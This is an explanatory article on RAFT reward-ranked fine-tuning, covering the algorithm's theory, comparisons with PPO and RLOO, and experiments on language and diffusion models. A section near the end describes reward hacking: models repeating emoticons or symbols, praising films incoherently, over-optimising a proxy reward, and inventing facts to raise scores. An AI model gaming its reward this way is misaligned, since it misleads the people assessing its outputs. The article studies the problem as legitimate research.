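# RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and the LMFlow toolkit

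## How RAFT works: from the April 2023 draft to the published algorithm

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a method for training a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, on the best of its own outputs. The model generates many samples, a second model scores them, and ordinary fine-tuning on the high scorers follows. Then the cycle starts again. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed it as a simpler and more stable alternative to the reinforcement learning that developers were then using to fit chatbots to human preferences. They posted a first draft from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 13 April 2023, and a heavily revised version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that December. The code is part of LMFlow, an open-source toolkit for fine-tuning large models from the same university. (Retrieval-augmented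 fine-tuning and a computer-vision network for estimating motion share the acronym but have nothing to do with this method.)

### Reward models and PPO

A language model assigns a probability to any response y to a prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make a set of example responses more probable. It is stable and takes fairly little compute, but somebody has to supply the examples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better than to get an expert to write a good one. Reward models therefore learn from such comparisons.

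A reward model is a network, often a language model with one extra layer on top, that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r(x, y). Its training data are comparisons: two responses to one prompt, with a person's verdict on which is better. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

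−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 2.13 if the rejected response scores 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt, which matters a good deal for RAFT.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model as a stand-in for human judges. The standard RLHF algorithm in 2023 was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that response more or less probable, depending on whether the result was better or worse than another network, the critic, predicted. PPO also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, to compute a KL penalty. This penalty is weighted by a coefficient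 β and subtracted from the reward, and it grows as the trained model departs from its starting point. A PPO run therefore usually holds four models in memory at once (trained, reference, reward and critic), and it has many settings to tune. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) made the same criticism in *RRHF*, also in April 2023.

RAFT is closely related to several other methods. Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues described in 2017, trains a network to imitate the moves found by a slower search. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes a language model on its own chains of reasoning that end in the right answer. Best-of-K sampling involves no training, but each use requires generating K responses and returning the one with the highest reward. RRHF, like RAFT, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring response, but it adds a ranking loss that penalises the model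 whenever it gives a worse response a higher probability than a better one.

### The first draft and its ranking problem

In the April draft, RAFT takes a batch of b prompts, generates one response to each, scores them all, keeps the top fraction 1/K of the whole batch, and fine-tunes the model on those responses. The draft's term for this batch-wide ranking is "global ranking". In its experiment on film reviews, the batch size was 1,280 and the acceptance ratio 1/K was 0.2, which leaves 256 texts per round.

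Under this rule, each response is ranked only against responses to other prompts, and a reward model trained on comparisons gives no firm basis for that ranking. Suppose we add f(x), an amount that depends only on the prompt, to every score. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the gap between their scores, the predicted preference and the training loss all stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent and describe the ambiguity as a well-known feature of this family of models. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof. The human comparisons therefore don't determine the general level of each prompt's scores, which depends instead on the network's initialisation and how it generalises.

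An invented example makes the consequence easy to see. Two prompts have four responses each, and we want to keep two of the eight.

| | Rewards for prompt A | Rewards for prompt B | Best per prompt | Best two of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3.0, 2.5, 2.8, 2.2 | −1.0, 0.2, −0.5, −2.0 | 3.0 (A) and 0.2 (B) | 3.0 and 2.8, both A |
| B's scores plus 5 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.8, 2.2 | 4.0, 5.2, 4.5, 3.0 | 3.0 (A) and 5.2 (B) | 5.2 and 4.5, both B |

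Both rows describe the same human preferences and differ only by a constant that the training data cannot determine. In each row, for example, B's second response beats B's first by 1.2 points, which corresponds to a 77% chance that a person would prefer it. Per-prompt ranking picks the same two responses in both rows. Pooling picks two responses from A in one row and two from B in the other, so changing the constant changes which prompt the model is fine-tuned on.

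Dong and colleagues gave this as their reason for switching. They wrote that because the reward model learns from rankings under a single prompt, comparing rewards across prompts is "meaningless". That is perhaps a little strong, since a network may well learn reward levels that carry some information across prompts. But nothing in the loss forces it to, and relying on those levels would be odd when ranking within each prompt is so easy. The same ambiguity does less harm to PPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, so a shift in one prompt's scores may make PPO's training noisier but does not change the optimal policy. Under batch-wide ranking, such a shift changes which prompts the model trains on.

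The published paper keeps batch-wide ranking as an option for rewards that mean the same thing whatever the prompt. Some of the draft's rewards were of this kind. In its experiment on everyday conversation, a fixed formula scored each reply by combining its similarity to a reference reply with a classifier's estimate of whether it had the right intent. When scores are comparable across prompts, Dong and colleagues call batch-wide ranking more sample-efficient than ranking per prompt. For the same number of responses generated and kept, the best of the whole batch always have an average reward at least as high as the best per prompt. With the original scores above, the averages are 2.9 for batch-wide ranking and 1.6 for ranking per prompt.

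Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the two rules on a grid of five prompts with four responses each. Choosing the best response per prompt gives an average reward of 0.76. Choosing the best five overall gives 0.78, but takes two responses from the third prompt and none from the fifth. Even with a trustworthy reward scale, then, choosing overall shifts the training set towards prompts on which the model already does well. Lambert classes RAFT as a form of rejection sampling, which he calls one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and he leaves the choice between the rules to experiment.

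### The published algorithm

The December version works in rounds, each with three steps.

1. Draw b prompts and generate K responses to each at temperature λ.
2. Score all the responses with the reward model and keep, for each prompt, the one with the highest reward. This leaves b pairs of prompt and response.
3. Fine-tune the current model on those b pairs, then go back to the first step with the improved model and a new batch of prompts.

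The rounds continue until the reward stops rising. The paper's main language experiments used b = 2,048. With K = 32, the largest value in the appendix's run names, each round generates 65,536 responses and keeps 2,048 of them. The model then trains on them twice.

The acceptance ratio is still 1/K, but K is now the number of candidate responses for each place in the training set, so a larger K means stricter selection. The temperature λ controls variety. Sampling raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/λ and rescales them, so a low λ concentrates on the most likely responses and a high λ spreads the choice more widely. If λ is so low that all K responses to a prompt are nearly identical, picking the best achieves almost nothing, however large K is, but a very high λ fills the batch with poor text.

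Dong and colleagues list b, 1/K and λ as RAFT's only hyperparameters, but someone must also choose the learning rate and number of passes for the fine-tuning step. PPO needs those two settings as well, plus a KL coefficient, a clip ratio that limits the size of each update, a discount factor and a parameter for estimating how much better than expected a response was.

RAFT selects responses by rank, so the size of the rewards doesn't matter. Multiplying every score by ten, subtracting a constant, or applying any other increasing function doesn't change which response is selected. PPO uses the scores themselves, and its users commonly adjust them first. For their PPO runs, Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from the output of one reward model so that training would begin with rewards near zero.

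### Why train on the best of K?

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective without any penalty, which is to find the model whose responses have the highest expected reward over the distribution of prompts. The derivation assumes, for simplicity, that the model is flexible enough to reach the maximum on every prompt separately. The ideal model then puts probability 1 on the highest-reward response to each prompt.

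Nobody can find that response by search. The experiments capped responses at 128 tokens, and the LLaMA models they used have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^577 possible full-length responses. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of good examples does not solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues appeal to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from data that has already been gathered. For a model trained on such a dataset to compete with the ideal policy, the dataset has to cover everything that policy might do, which is hard with so many possible outputs.

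Sampling from the model can approximate the ideal. On average, the best of K responses has a higher reward than 8 in 9 of the model's responses when K is 8, and than 32 in 33 when K is 32. As K grows, it approaches the best response the model can produce. Fine-tuning on these best responses teaches the model to produce in one attempt roughly what it previously needed K attempts to find. In effect, RAFT does the extra sampling during training instead of each time the model is used.

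Why not simply take an enormous K and do this once? Dong and colleagues give an upper bound on the gain. If the rewards lie in a range of width B, then best-of-K raises the mean reward by at most

√((B²/2) log K),

with the natural logarithm. As a number, the bound is of little use. At K = 8 it already comes to 1.02 times B, and no average can rise by more than the full width of the range. The shape is the informative part. Going from K = 8 to K = 32 quadruples the sampling but increases this term by only about 29%. The bound is somewhat pessimistic about the growth, too. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the expected gain goes from 1.42 standard deviations at K = 8 to 2.07 at K = 32, a rise of about 45%. That is still a poor return on four times the work.

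RAFT can make further gains by repeating the round. Fine-tuning improves the model's typical response, so the next K samples start from a higher level and selection adds a new gain. Four rounds at K = 8 use as many samples as one round at K = 32. In the bell-curve case, if each round copied its winners perfectly and the spread of rewards never changed, the four rounds would raise the average reward by 5.7 standard deviations, against 2.07 for the single large round. In practice, fine-tuning copies imperfectly, and a model that keeps training on its own highest-reward responses tends to produce increasingly similar ones, which reduces the gain from selection. The comparison still explains why repeated rounds are central to RAFT, whereas the rejection sampling recipe that Lambert describes is a single pass from a starting checkpoint.

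### The optional KL penalty

An ideal model that gives only the highest-scoring response is a good target only if the scores are right. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and picking the maximum of K scores favours responses that it overrates. RAFT can therefore lead to reward hacking, which means gaining reward through the reward model's errors. When the team advertised the draft on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *an alternative of ppo towards alignment*, one reader objected that nothing in the method appeared to limit how bad these overrated responses could be, which seems correct for the basic algorithm.

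The published paper has an optional remedy, which it borrows from PPO. Rank the responses by an adjusted reward,

r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p0(y | x)),

where p is the probability of the response under the current model and p0 its probability under the initial one. A response loses points if training has made it much more probable than it was at the start. In practice this means running both models over the samples in the second step to get the two probabilities; the fine-tuning in the third step stays the same. In the very first round the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero and has no effect.

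The adjustment makes RAFT's ranking depend on the scale of the rewards, though adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt still changes nothing. For example, if two responses have rewards of 3.0 and 2.8 and log-ratios of 4 and 1, and β is 0.1, the adjusted rewards are 2.6 and 2.7, so the second response ranks higher. Doubling the original rewards preserves their order but changes the adjusted values to 5.6 and 5.5, so the first response ranks higher. The penalty therefore adds a fourth hyperparameter to RAFT, β, which users have to choose with the scale of their reward model in mind, as with PPO.

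### Separate steps, and samples from elsewhere

PPO updates the model on responses it has just generated, and each update uses the reward, the KL penalty and the critic's estimate. RAFT generates, scores and fine-tunes in separate steps within each round. Generation needs only the language model, and no gradients flow back through the sampling, so the program doesn't have to store the intermediate results needed to compute them. It can save the responses to disk, replace the language model in memory with the reward model, score the responses, and then reload the language model for fine-tuning. Using the KL penalty adds two scoring passes, which can also run one after the other. Dong and colleagues say that hardware that can run supervised fine-tuning on a model can also run RAFT on it.

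The RAFT researchers trained two reward models, with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger agreed with the human choice in 81.73% of validation comparisons, against 75.79% for the smaller. RAFT could have run with either, but PPO ran out of memory with the larger one on the team's eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, so they used the smaller one to compare the two methods.

According to the April 2023 draft, RAFT saves computation as well as memory, because generating a response takes less computation than training on it and RAFT trains on only a fraction of what it generates. But generation is slow because language models produce one token at a time. For RRHF, Yuan and colleagues report that sampling four responses per prompt took 4 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, about as long as the training that followed. At K = 32, generation would probably take up most of a round, although RAFT can use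 fast batch inference for it.

The fine-tuning step needs only pairs of prompts and responses, so the responses can come from sources other than the model being trained. The LessWrong post suggests adding samples from other models or human writers to make the candidates more varied, and the published paper suggests getting better ones from GPT-4 or from a longer prompt that includes worked examples. The reward model ranks them all in the same way. RRHF was designed around such mixtures, whereas Dong and colleagues treated fresh samples from the model being trained as the main case. As in reinforcement learning, the source of the data then improves along with the model. A fixed set of outside responses does not improve, so once the model matches the best of them, further rounds of training on that set add little.

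## The 2023 language-model experiments and the claim of stability over PPO

The RAFT team's first tests, for the April 2023 draft, were small. In one, Meta's language model LLaMA-7B continued the openings of IMDB film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. Another used the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B and a reward for avoiding toxic language. RAFT and PPO reduced the model's toxicity score by nearly the same amount, from 0.198 to 0.104 with RAFT and to 0.108 with PPO.

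At a larger learning rate, however, the draft reports that RAFT had a worse trade-off than PPO between reward and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts reference text (lower is better). The team also used a learning rate ten times higher for the dialogue experiments described below than for the film reviews, so the learning rate does seem to need some care.

### The main comparison

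For the published paper, Dong and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They first trained LLaMA-7B with supervised fine-tuning for one pass over the 112,000 preferred replies, and both RAFT and PPO started from the resulting model. A reward model with 3 billion parameters scored the outputs of both. They dropped prompts longer than 256 tokens, which left 82,147 for training, and RAFT drew 2,048 of these per round. For PPO, they used the open-source library TRL and searched over three KL coefficients and two learning rates. They then measured reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and perplexity on about 6,000 held-out preferred replies.

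| | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies in the dataset | 1.873 | – | 154.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 119.9 |
| SFT model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.160 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8, λ = 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32, λ = 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |
| RAFT, K = 32, λ = 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 | 150.0 |

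The paper's main comparison is between RAFT with K = 32 and λ = 1.0 and PPO with β = 0.1. RAFT does better on both reward and perplexity. Both reward averages cover the same prompts, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels, and we can convert the gap into a predicted preference. If the reward model is right and the gap is the same on every prompt, RAFT's lead of 0.217 points over PPO means a 55% chance that a person would prefer RAFT's answer. RAFT's lead over the SFT model is 1.52 points, which corresponds to 82%, and PPO's lead over the SFT model corresponds to 79%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from optimising the reward, and using RAFT instead of PPO adds a little more.

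Replies from models trained with either method also score higher than the replies that people preferred in the dataset. The trained models may write better replies, but a model that had learned to exploit the reward model would get the same result.

RAFT was also faster, taking 5 to 7 hours compared with 8.7 for PPO. One reason, in an earlier version of the experiment, was that each GPU could process eight examples at a time with RAFT but only three with PPO.

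### K, temperature and the KL penalty

With λ at 0.85, the reward was 2.180 at K = 8, 2.251 at K = 16 and 2.329 at K = 32, while perplexity stayed the same. Quadrupling K added 0.15 points, about a tenth of RAFT's gain over the SFT model at K = 8.

Temperature had even less effect on the reward. At K = 8, temperatures of 0.7, 0.85 and 1.0 gave rewards of 2.198, 2.180 and 2.143. The main benefit of a higher temperature was more varied text. The share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.230 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.263 at 1.0, compared with 0.250 for the SFT model. Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the model still generates reasonable text, with a larger K to make up for the lost reward. They warn that at higher temperatures the SFT model may produce random symbols and make training unstable.

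The temperature runs also show that RAFT training did not give the model the full gain from best-of-K sampling. Before training, the best of eight responses had an average reward of 3.41, 2.91 and 2.48 at the three temperatures. None of the trained models reached the figure for its own temperature, even after repeated rounds. Some of the shortfall may come from moving to new prompts, since the reward at λ = 0.7 was much lower in testing than in training.

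The KL penalty worked as intended, keeping the model closer to its starting point but lowering the reward. With K = 8 and λ = 1.0, the reward fell from 2.143 without a penalty to 2.087, 2.038 and 2.029 as β rose to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. Perplexity stayed between 3.92 and 3.95, and even that difference may be mostly rounding. All the perplexities in the paper match multiples of 1/64, as expected with 16-bit arithmetic, and 0.03 is about two of those steps. PPO was far more sensitive to its β. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the reward by 0.083 and perplexity by 0.313.

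The team also tried distillation, using the LLaMA-7B run's samples to fine-tune GPT-Neo-2.7B. The smaller model's reward rose from −1.23 to 0.739, compared with 0.210 when it trained on its own samples.

### What does "stable" mean?

Dong and colleagues repeatedly call RAFT more stable than PPO. They use "stable" to describe several properties, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

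In the plainest sense, stability means that training runs don't fail. The evidence for this comes from an earlier draft of the paper, which reports a similar experiment on HH-RLHF with a weaker reward model. RAFT converged every time with the chosen settings. Some PPO runs collapsed midway, and the model then repeated the same strings or refused to answer. The team restarted failed runs and averaged three successful ones, so the draft's PPO scores exclude the failures. Changes in how the model generated text also caused problems for PPO. When the team required replies of at least 60 tokens, almost half of the KL estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

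In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning is unstable on language models. They ran PPO on several models and datasets, including LLaMA-7B with HH-RLHF, and found that clipping, which guards against overly large updates, affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Removing it did no harm. They explain that a pretrained and fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so overly large updates are rare. The failures that the RAFT team saw may therefore have had more to do with their PPO setup and a poor reward model than with reinforcement learning in general.

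"Stable" can also mean that the method has few settings and doesn't depend much on their values. The published results support this well. Across the nine RAFT configurations for LLaMA-7B, which vary K, temperature and the KL penalty, reward stays between 2.03 and 2.33 and perplexity between 3.92 and 4.03. But all nine use the same learning rate, the setting that had caused trouble in the April draft.

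The team also points to perplexity, which usually worsened quickly during PPO training as the reward increased but changed little with RAFT. However, RAFT has the better perplexity for a given reward only once the reward passes about 1.85. Its first rounds of fine-tuning change the model considerably, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that RAFT may not outperform PPO when the goal is only a slight modification. The perplexity is measured on the dataset's preferred replies, so a low value means that the model still predicts that kind of reply well. It doesn't directly measure the fluency of the model's own answers.

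RAFT's indifference to reward scale needs no experiment: without a KL penalty, it follows from selecting by rank.

RAFT's tolerance of noisy rewards is less clear-cut. Dong and colleagues claim it based on three noise tests in their appendix, and a simple calculation shows why we should expect some tolerance. Suppose the true rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, and we add random noise with the same spread. The response with the highest noisy score out of 32 then has an average true reward 1.46 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.07 without noise. Selection still favors better responses, though less strongly, and the random errors tend to average out over 2,048 prompts.

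Yet Ahmadian and colleagues found RAFT less robust to noise than a simple reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). Like RAFT, RLOO generates K responses per prompt, but it trains on all of them. Each response gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. For four responses with rewards of 3.0, 2.5, 2.8 and 2.2, the weights are 0.50, −0.17, 0.23 and −0.57. Training makes the responses with positive weights more probable and the other two less probable, whereas RAFT fine-tunes only on the first.

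If noise raises the third score from 2.8 to 3.1, RAFT switches entirely to the third response. Under RLOO, the first response's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the third's rises from 0.23 to 0.53, so training still encourages both. This probably explains part of RLOO's advantage. It is consistent with the claim that RAFT handles noise better than PPO, but it means that methods that use reinforcement learning can tolerate noise too.

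### How fair was the comparison with PPO?

RAFT updated all of the model's weights. PPO ran out of memory that way, so the team trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This might have held PPO back. The earlier draft has a useful check, because the team also ran RAFT with LoRA there:

| Earlier draft's experiment | Reward | Perplexity |
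|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2.781 | 3.031 |
| PPO with LoRA | 3.448 | 3.828 |
| RAFT with LoRA | 3.444 | 3.156 |
| RAFT, all weights (two entries) | 3.451 and 3.458 | 3.281 and 3.125 |

These rewards come from a different reward model, so they are not comparable with the later ones. LoRA barely hurt RAFT's performance, and RAFT kept its lead in perplexity when both methods used it. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the perplexity gap, though it might still affect PPO more than RAFT. The two methods tied on reward, given margins of error of about 0.025. This RAFT run used K = 8, and the published rewards at K = 8 are similarly close, at 2.143 for RAFT and 2.160 for PPO with β = 0.05. RAFT leads in reward only with more sampling, but it leads in perplexity in both experiments.

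PPO couldn't run with the larger reward model, so the experiments used the smaller one for both methods. This kept the comparison even but left out one of RAFT's practical advantages, its ability to use the larger model.

The PPO baseline seems reasonably tuned, if not ideally. Ahmadian and colleagues tested four values of the parameter that PPO uses to estimate how much better than expected a response was. A value of 1.0 worked best, followed by 0.95, the value the RAFT team used. Even so, the simplest policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets, and RLOO beat both PPO and RAFT in every case. PPO was the standard baseline in 2023 but not the strongest one available, and much of the case against its complexity supports simpler reinforcement learning methods as well as RAFT.

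A more basic problem is that the test reward comes from the same reward model that guided the training, so it shows only how well each method optimises that model. Dong and colleagues therefore added comparisons on 100 prompts, in which GPT-4 and human judges could pick a winner or declare a tie. These comparisons are more independent, but with only 100 prompts the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. They can establish a large difference in quality but could easily miss one as small as the 55% preference that the rewards imply.

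Length complicates those judgements. RAFT's answers were 22% longer than PPO's (156 against 128 on the paper's measure), and judges may favour detail for its own sake. The reward model could have the same bias, since the team saw training reward rise with response length when using an earlier reward model. In the published experiment, however, longer answers did not always earn higher rewards. Among the RAFT runs at λ = 0.85, the one with the highest reward had the shortest answers, and PPO's reward rose slightly as its answers got shorter. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole reward gap, but it does account for some of RAFT's apparent diversity. RAFT's answers contained 21% more word pairs that occur only once, but longer texts tend to contain more of them, and PPO's share of distinct word pairs was slightly higher, at 0.262 against 0.258.

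### Reward hacking and inspection

The earlier draft's reward model agreed with the human choice in only 68% of comparisons. Some PPO runs produced models that repeated the emoticons ":)" and ";)" because this raised their reward. The team learned to recognise the problem by a sudden drop in the diversity of the text, and restarted training whenever it appeared. RAFT's samples contained repeated "#" signs, but a filter that deleted them before fine-tuning was enough to fix this. Such a filter fits naturally between RAFT's separate steps and is much harder to add to PPO.

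Habitual praise in the film reviews is a less conspicuous kind of reward hacking. In all three examples printed in the draft, the RAFT model praises the acting or the cast. One prompt calls the film "absolutely HORRENDOUS", and the model goes on to write "The scenery, the acting, the story - perfect!" The continuation has the positive sentiment that the reward favors, but it makes no sense in that review.

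In a more controlled test, Dong and colleagues trained models with RAFT and PPO against a proxy reward model and tracked their scores on a separate "gold" model, which stood in for true quality. Both methods over-optimised the proxy: beyond some point, a higher proxy reward no longer brought a higher gold reward. RAFT's use of supervised fine-tuning evidently doesn't prevent this. The result also shows the limits of the noise tests, since random errors largely cancel across responses, but a language model can learn to produce the kind of answer that a reward model consistently overrates.

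Dong and colleagues argue that people can reduce the problem by inspecting the selected samples, since the model will learn from these. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 responses has a flaw that always gets the top score, and that the fine-tuned model copies the selected responses perfectly. With K = 32, about 0.3% of the responses selected in the first round have the flaw, or 6 or 7 out of 2,048. The share rises to about 10% in the second round and 96% in the third. Someone who checks a few dozen samples per round would probably miss the flaw in the first round but notice it in the second, before it appears in nearly all the selected responses. Real fine-tuning copies less perfectly, which would leave more time to notice the flaw.

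This works only if the flaw is visible. In another of the draft's examples, a conversation about the strongest hurricane to hit the United States, the RAFT model's reply wrongly describes the 1938 hurricane as the second most intense storm ever recorded. It also puts the death toll at over 6,000, when it was in the hundreds. PPO's shorter reply correctly describes the 1935 hurricane as stronger than Katrina. Someone skimming thousands of replies would probably notice emoticons but could easily mistake the invented death toll for helpful detail.

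Inspecting the selected samples also doesn't answer most of the LessWrong reader's objection about unlimited reward-model errors. One of the reader's worries was that training could encourage bad behaviour on untested inputs, but the selected samples cover only the training prompts. The KL penalty discourages change more generally, but it doesn't set a limit either. With β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates a response by one point cancels the penalty for making that response 22,000 times more probable than it was at the start.

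## RAFT on image models and its implementation in LMFlow

RAFT's three steps don't require the output to be text, so Dong and colleagues also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that generates images from written prompts. A diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by the prompt, removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. RAFT needs only the finished images and a score for each, not the intermediate steps.

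The fine-tuning step is then ordinary diffusion training. The program takes a selected image, adds a known amount of random noise ε, and has the network estimate that noise. The loss is the squared error

‖ε̂(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²,

where x_t is the noisy image, t the noise level, c the prompt and ε̂ the network's estimate. The program doesn't need any record of how the model originally made the picture.

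### Restoring small pictures

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally does well at 512×512 pixels but badly at 256×256, even though its training began at the smaller size. Dong and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill during later training. They used RAFT to restore the model's performance at 256×256.

Their prompts were the ten labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The reward came from an aesthetic predictor, which estimates how attractive people would find an image. The predictor builds on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The team trained with LoRA, a batch size of 10 and an acceptance ratio of 0.05, which means K = 20. If batch size means the same as in the language experiments, each round generated 200 images and kept ten.

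Before training, the average aesthetic score was 4.63 for the CIFAR-10 labels and 4.64 for labels from CIFAR-100, which the team kept out of training. The CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, were 23.4 and 21.6. Dong and colleagues report significant improvements on both sets of labels. The CLIP score is more informative than the aesthetic score because it was not the reward, and a model could learn to raise its aesthetic score without drawing a recognisable truck. The two scores are not fully independent, though, since the aesthetic predictor also relies on CLIP.

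The improvement on unseen labels is encouraging but not very surprising. The original fault affected pictures of that size whatever the subject, so training on cats and ships could plausibly fix it for other subjects too.

### Why was DDPO so much slower?

The team ran the same task with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that Black and colleagues introduced in May 2023. DDPO reached similar scores but took 415 minutes on a single A40 GPU, about 49 times as long as RAFT's 8.4 minutes.

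Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to how each method frames the problem. RAFT treats generating an image from a prompt as one decision, followed by one reward. DDPO treats every denoising step as a separate decision, with a reward only after the last one. AIhub's *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that DDPO does this because policy-gradient methods need the probability of the model's actions. That probability can only be approximated for a finished image, but it is exact and easy to compute for a single denoising step. Basic RAFT avoids this problem because it never uses an image's probability. The optional KL penalty would bring the problem back, since it compares the output's probability under two models.

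This probably accounts for only part of the 49-fold gap. Both methods run the whole denoising process for every image they generate, and RAFT then discards 19 of every 20. The total time therefore also depends on how many images each method uses and when its run stops. The paper lists RAFT's settings for this task but not DDPO's, so the ratio is best read as one timing on one task.

### Matching the picture to the prompt

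The second image test used the normal 512×512 size. Dong and colleagues had noticed that Stable Diffusion often gives too much weight to words about style and ignores the objects. For example, the prompt "monet style cat" might produce a convincing Monet-style image with no cat. The reward was the CLIP score between the image and its prompt. The batch size was 1, the acceptance ratio was again 0.05, and each stage ran for 800 iterations. If the acceptance ratio is interpreted as before, the model trained on the best of 20 images for a single prompt.

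The evidence is before-and-after pictures for a few prompts, with no average scores. The pictures show that RAFT can correct particular failures, but not whether the model became better at following prompts in general.

The method also depends on the starting model following the prompt occasionally. If one image in ten contains the cat, a batch of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one success. If only one in a hundred does, the chance falls to 18%. When all 20 fail, RAFT still keeps the highest-scoring image and trains the model on it.

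### Selection against newer reinforcement learning

Image researchers often call this approach rejection fine-tuning and now use it as a baseline for newer methods. The most direct comparison is in *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which adapts GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. GRPO scores each output against a group of others for the same prompt. One baseline in the paper fine-tunes on the highest-reward image in each group. Every 40 steps, the online version of this baseline updates the model that generates the images, so it is effectively RAFT with per-prompt ranking under another name.

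Every method used the same group size and only the update rule differed, so this is a fairly clean test of selection against reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning won by a wide margin, both on human preference and on composing scenes with the right objects. Fine-tuning on the best image kept improving during training, unlike another baseline that weighted all the images by their rewards. The researchers were testing their own method, so the result calls for some caution, but it suggests that the DDPO comparison did not settle the question for images.

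A likely reason is that RAFT learns nothing from the images it rejects, which at K = 20 are 95% of those it generates. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) divides a model's samples into a positive and a negative set. The distribution behind the positive set is always better than the current model, which is why training on it alone helps. But the difference between the two sets also gives a direction for improvement, which rejection fine-tuning does not use. RLOO's advantage over RAFT on language models probably has a similar explanation.

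Selection can still produce large gains on a modern model. In *FlowCPO* (2026), rejection fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a filtered dataset raised its score for rendering legible text from 0.47 to 0.70, slightly above the 0.68 of the larger version of the model before any fine-tuning. Its score for getting objects and their attributes right rose from 0.59 to 0.66. The starting scores come from single evaluations and the fine-tuned scores are averages over five runs, both at the same guidance strength, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Because the dataset was fixed, the experiment tests the value of filtering rather than of RAFT's repeated rounds.

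*CRAFT* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the supervised loss but uses more of the reward information than RAFT does. It filters images with three reward models, then weights each image's loss by how far its reward lies above or below its group's average. RAFT gives the best image a weight of one and all the others zero. Sun, Xie and colleagues prove that, for small updates, CRAFT's weighted loss gives a lower bound on the objective of group-based reinforcement learning.

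CRAFT's main result is that 100 training images are enough to beat several preference-optimization methods. Those images were selected from a much larger pool, generated from 10,000 prompts and several rewritten versions of each, so the method reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of generation. The model also reached a given level on one preference score 19.7 times faster than SPO, a rival method. That score was part of CRAFT's reward, but the model also came first on two measures that were not. None of the main baselines used reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't conflict with the one in *Flow-GRPO*.

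Selection and KL-penalised reinforcement learning are closer in theory than they look. Anil, Haque and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and two American universities, show that several variants of rejection-based fine-tuning implicitly maximise a reshaped reward with a KL penalty. For best-of-K the argument is short. Let p(x) be the current model's probability of image x, and F(x) the share of its images for that prompt that score lower. Leaving ties aside, the best of K samples has the distribution

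q(x) = K · p(x) · F(x)^(K−1).

This distribution maximises the average of log F(x) minus a KL penalty with β = 1/(K−1). Choosing K therefore also sets the strength of an implicit penalty, with β about 0.05 at K = 20. If fine-tuning copied the selected images perfectly, one round at K = 20 would make the very best images 20 times more probable and an image of median quality about 26,000 times less probable.

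In a single round, no output can become more than K times as probable. The hidden penalty measures distance from the current model, not the initial one, so this limit is multiplied by K with each round. After three rounds at K = 20, an output can be up to 8,000 times as probable as it was under the initial model. The optional penalty in the published algorithm always measures distance from the initial model.

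As a further refinement for diffusion models, Dong and colleagues suggested scoring half-finished images and picking the best. Anil and colleagues develop a related idea in P-GRAFT, which shapes the model's distribution at intermediate noise levels.

### LMFlow

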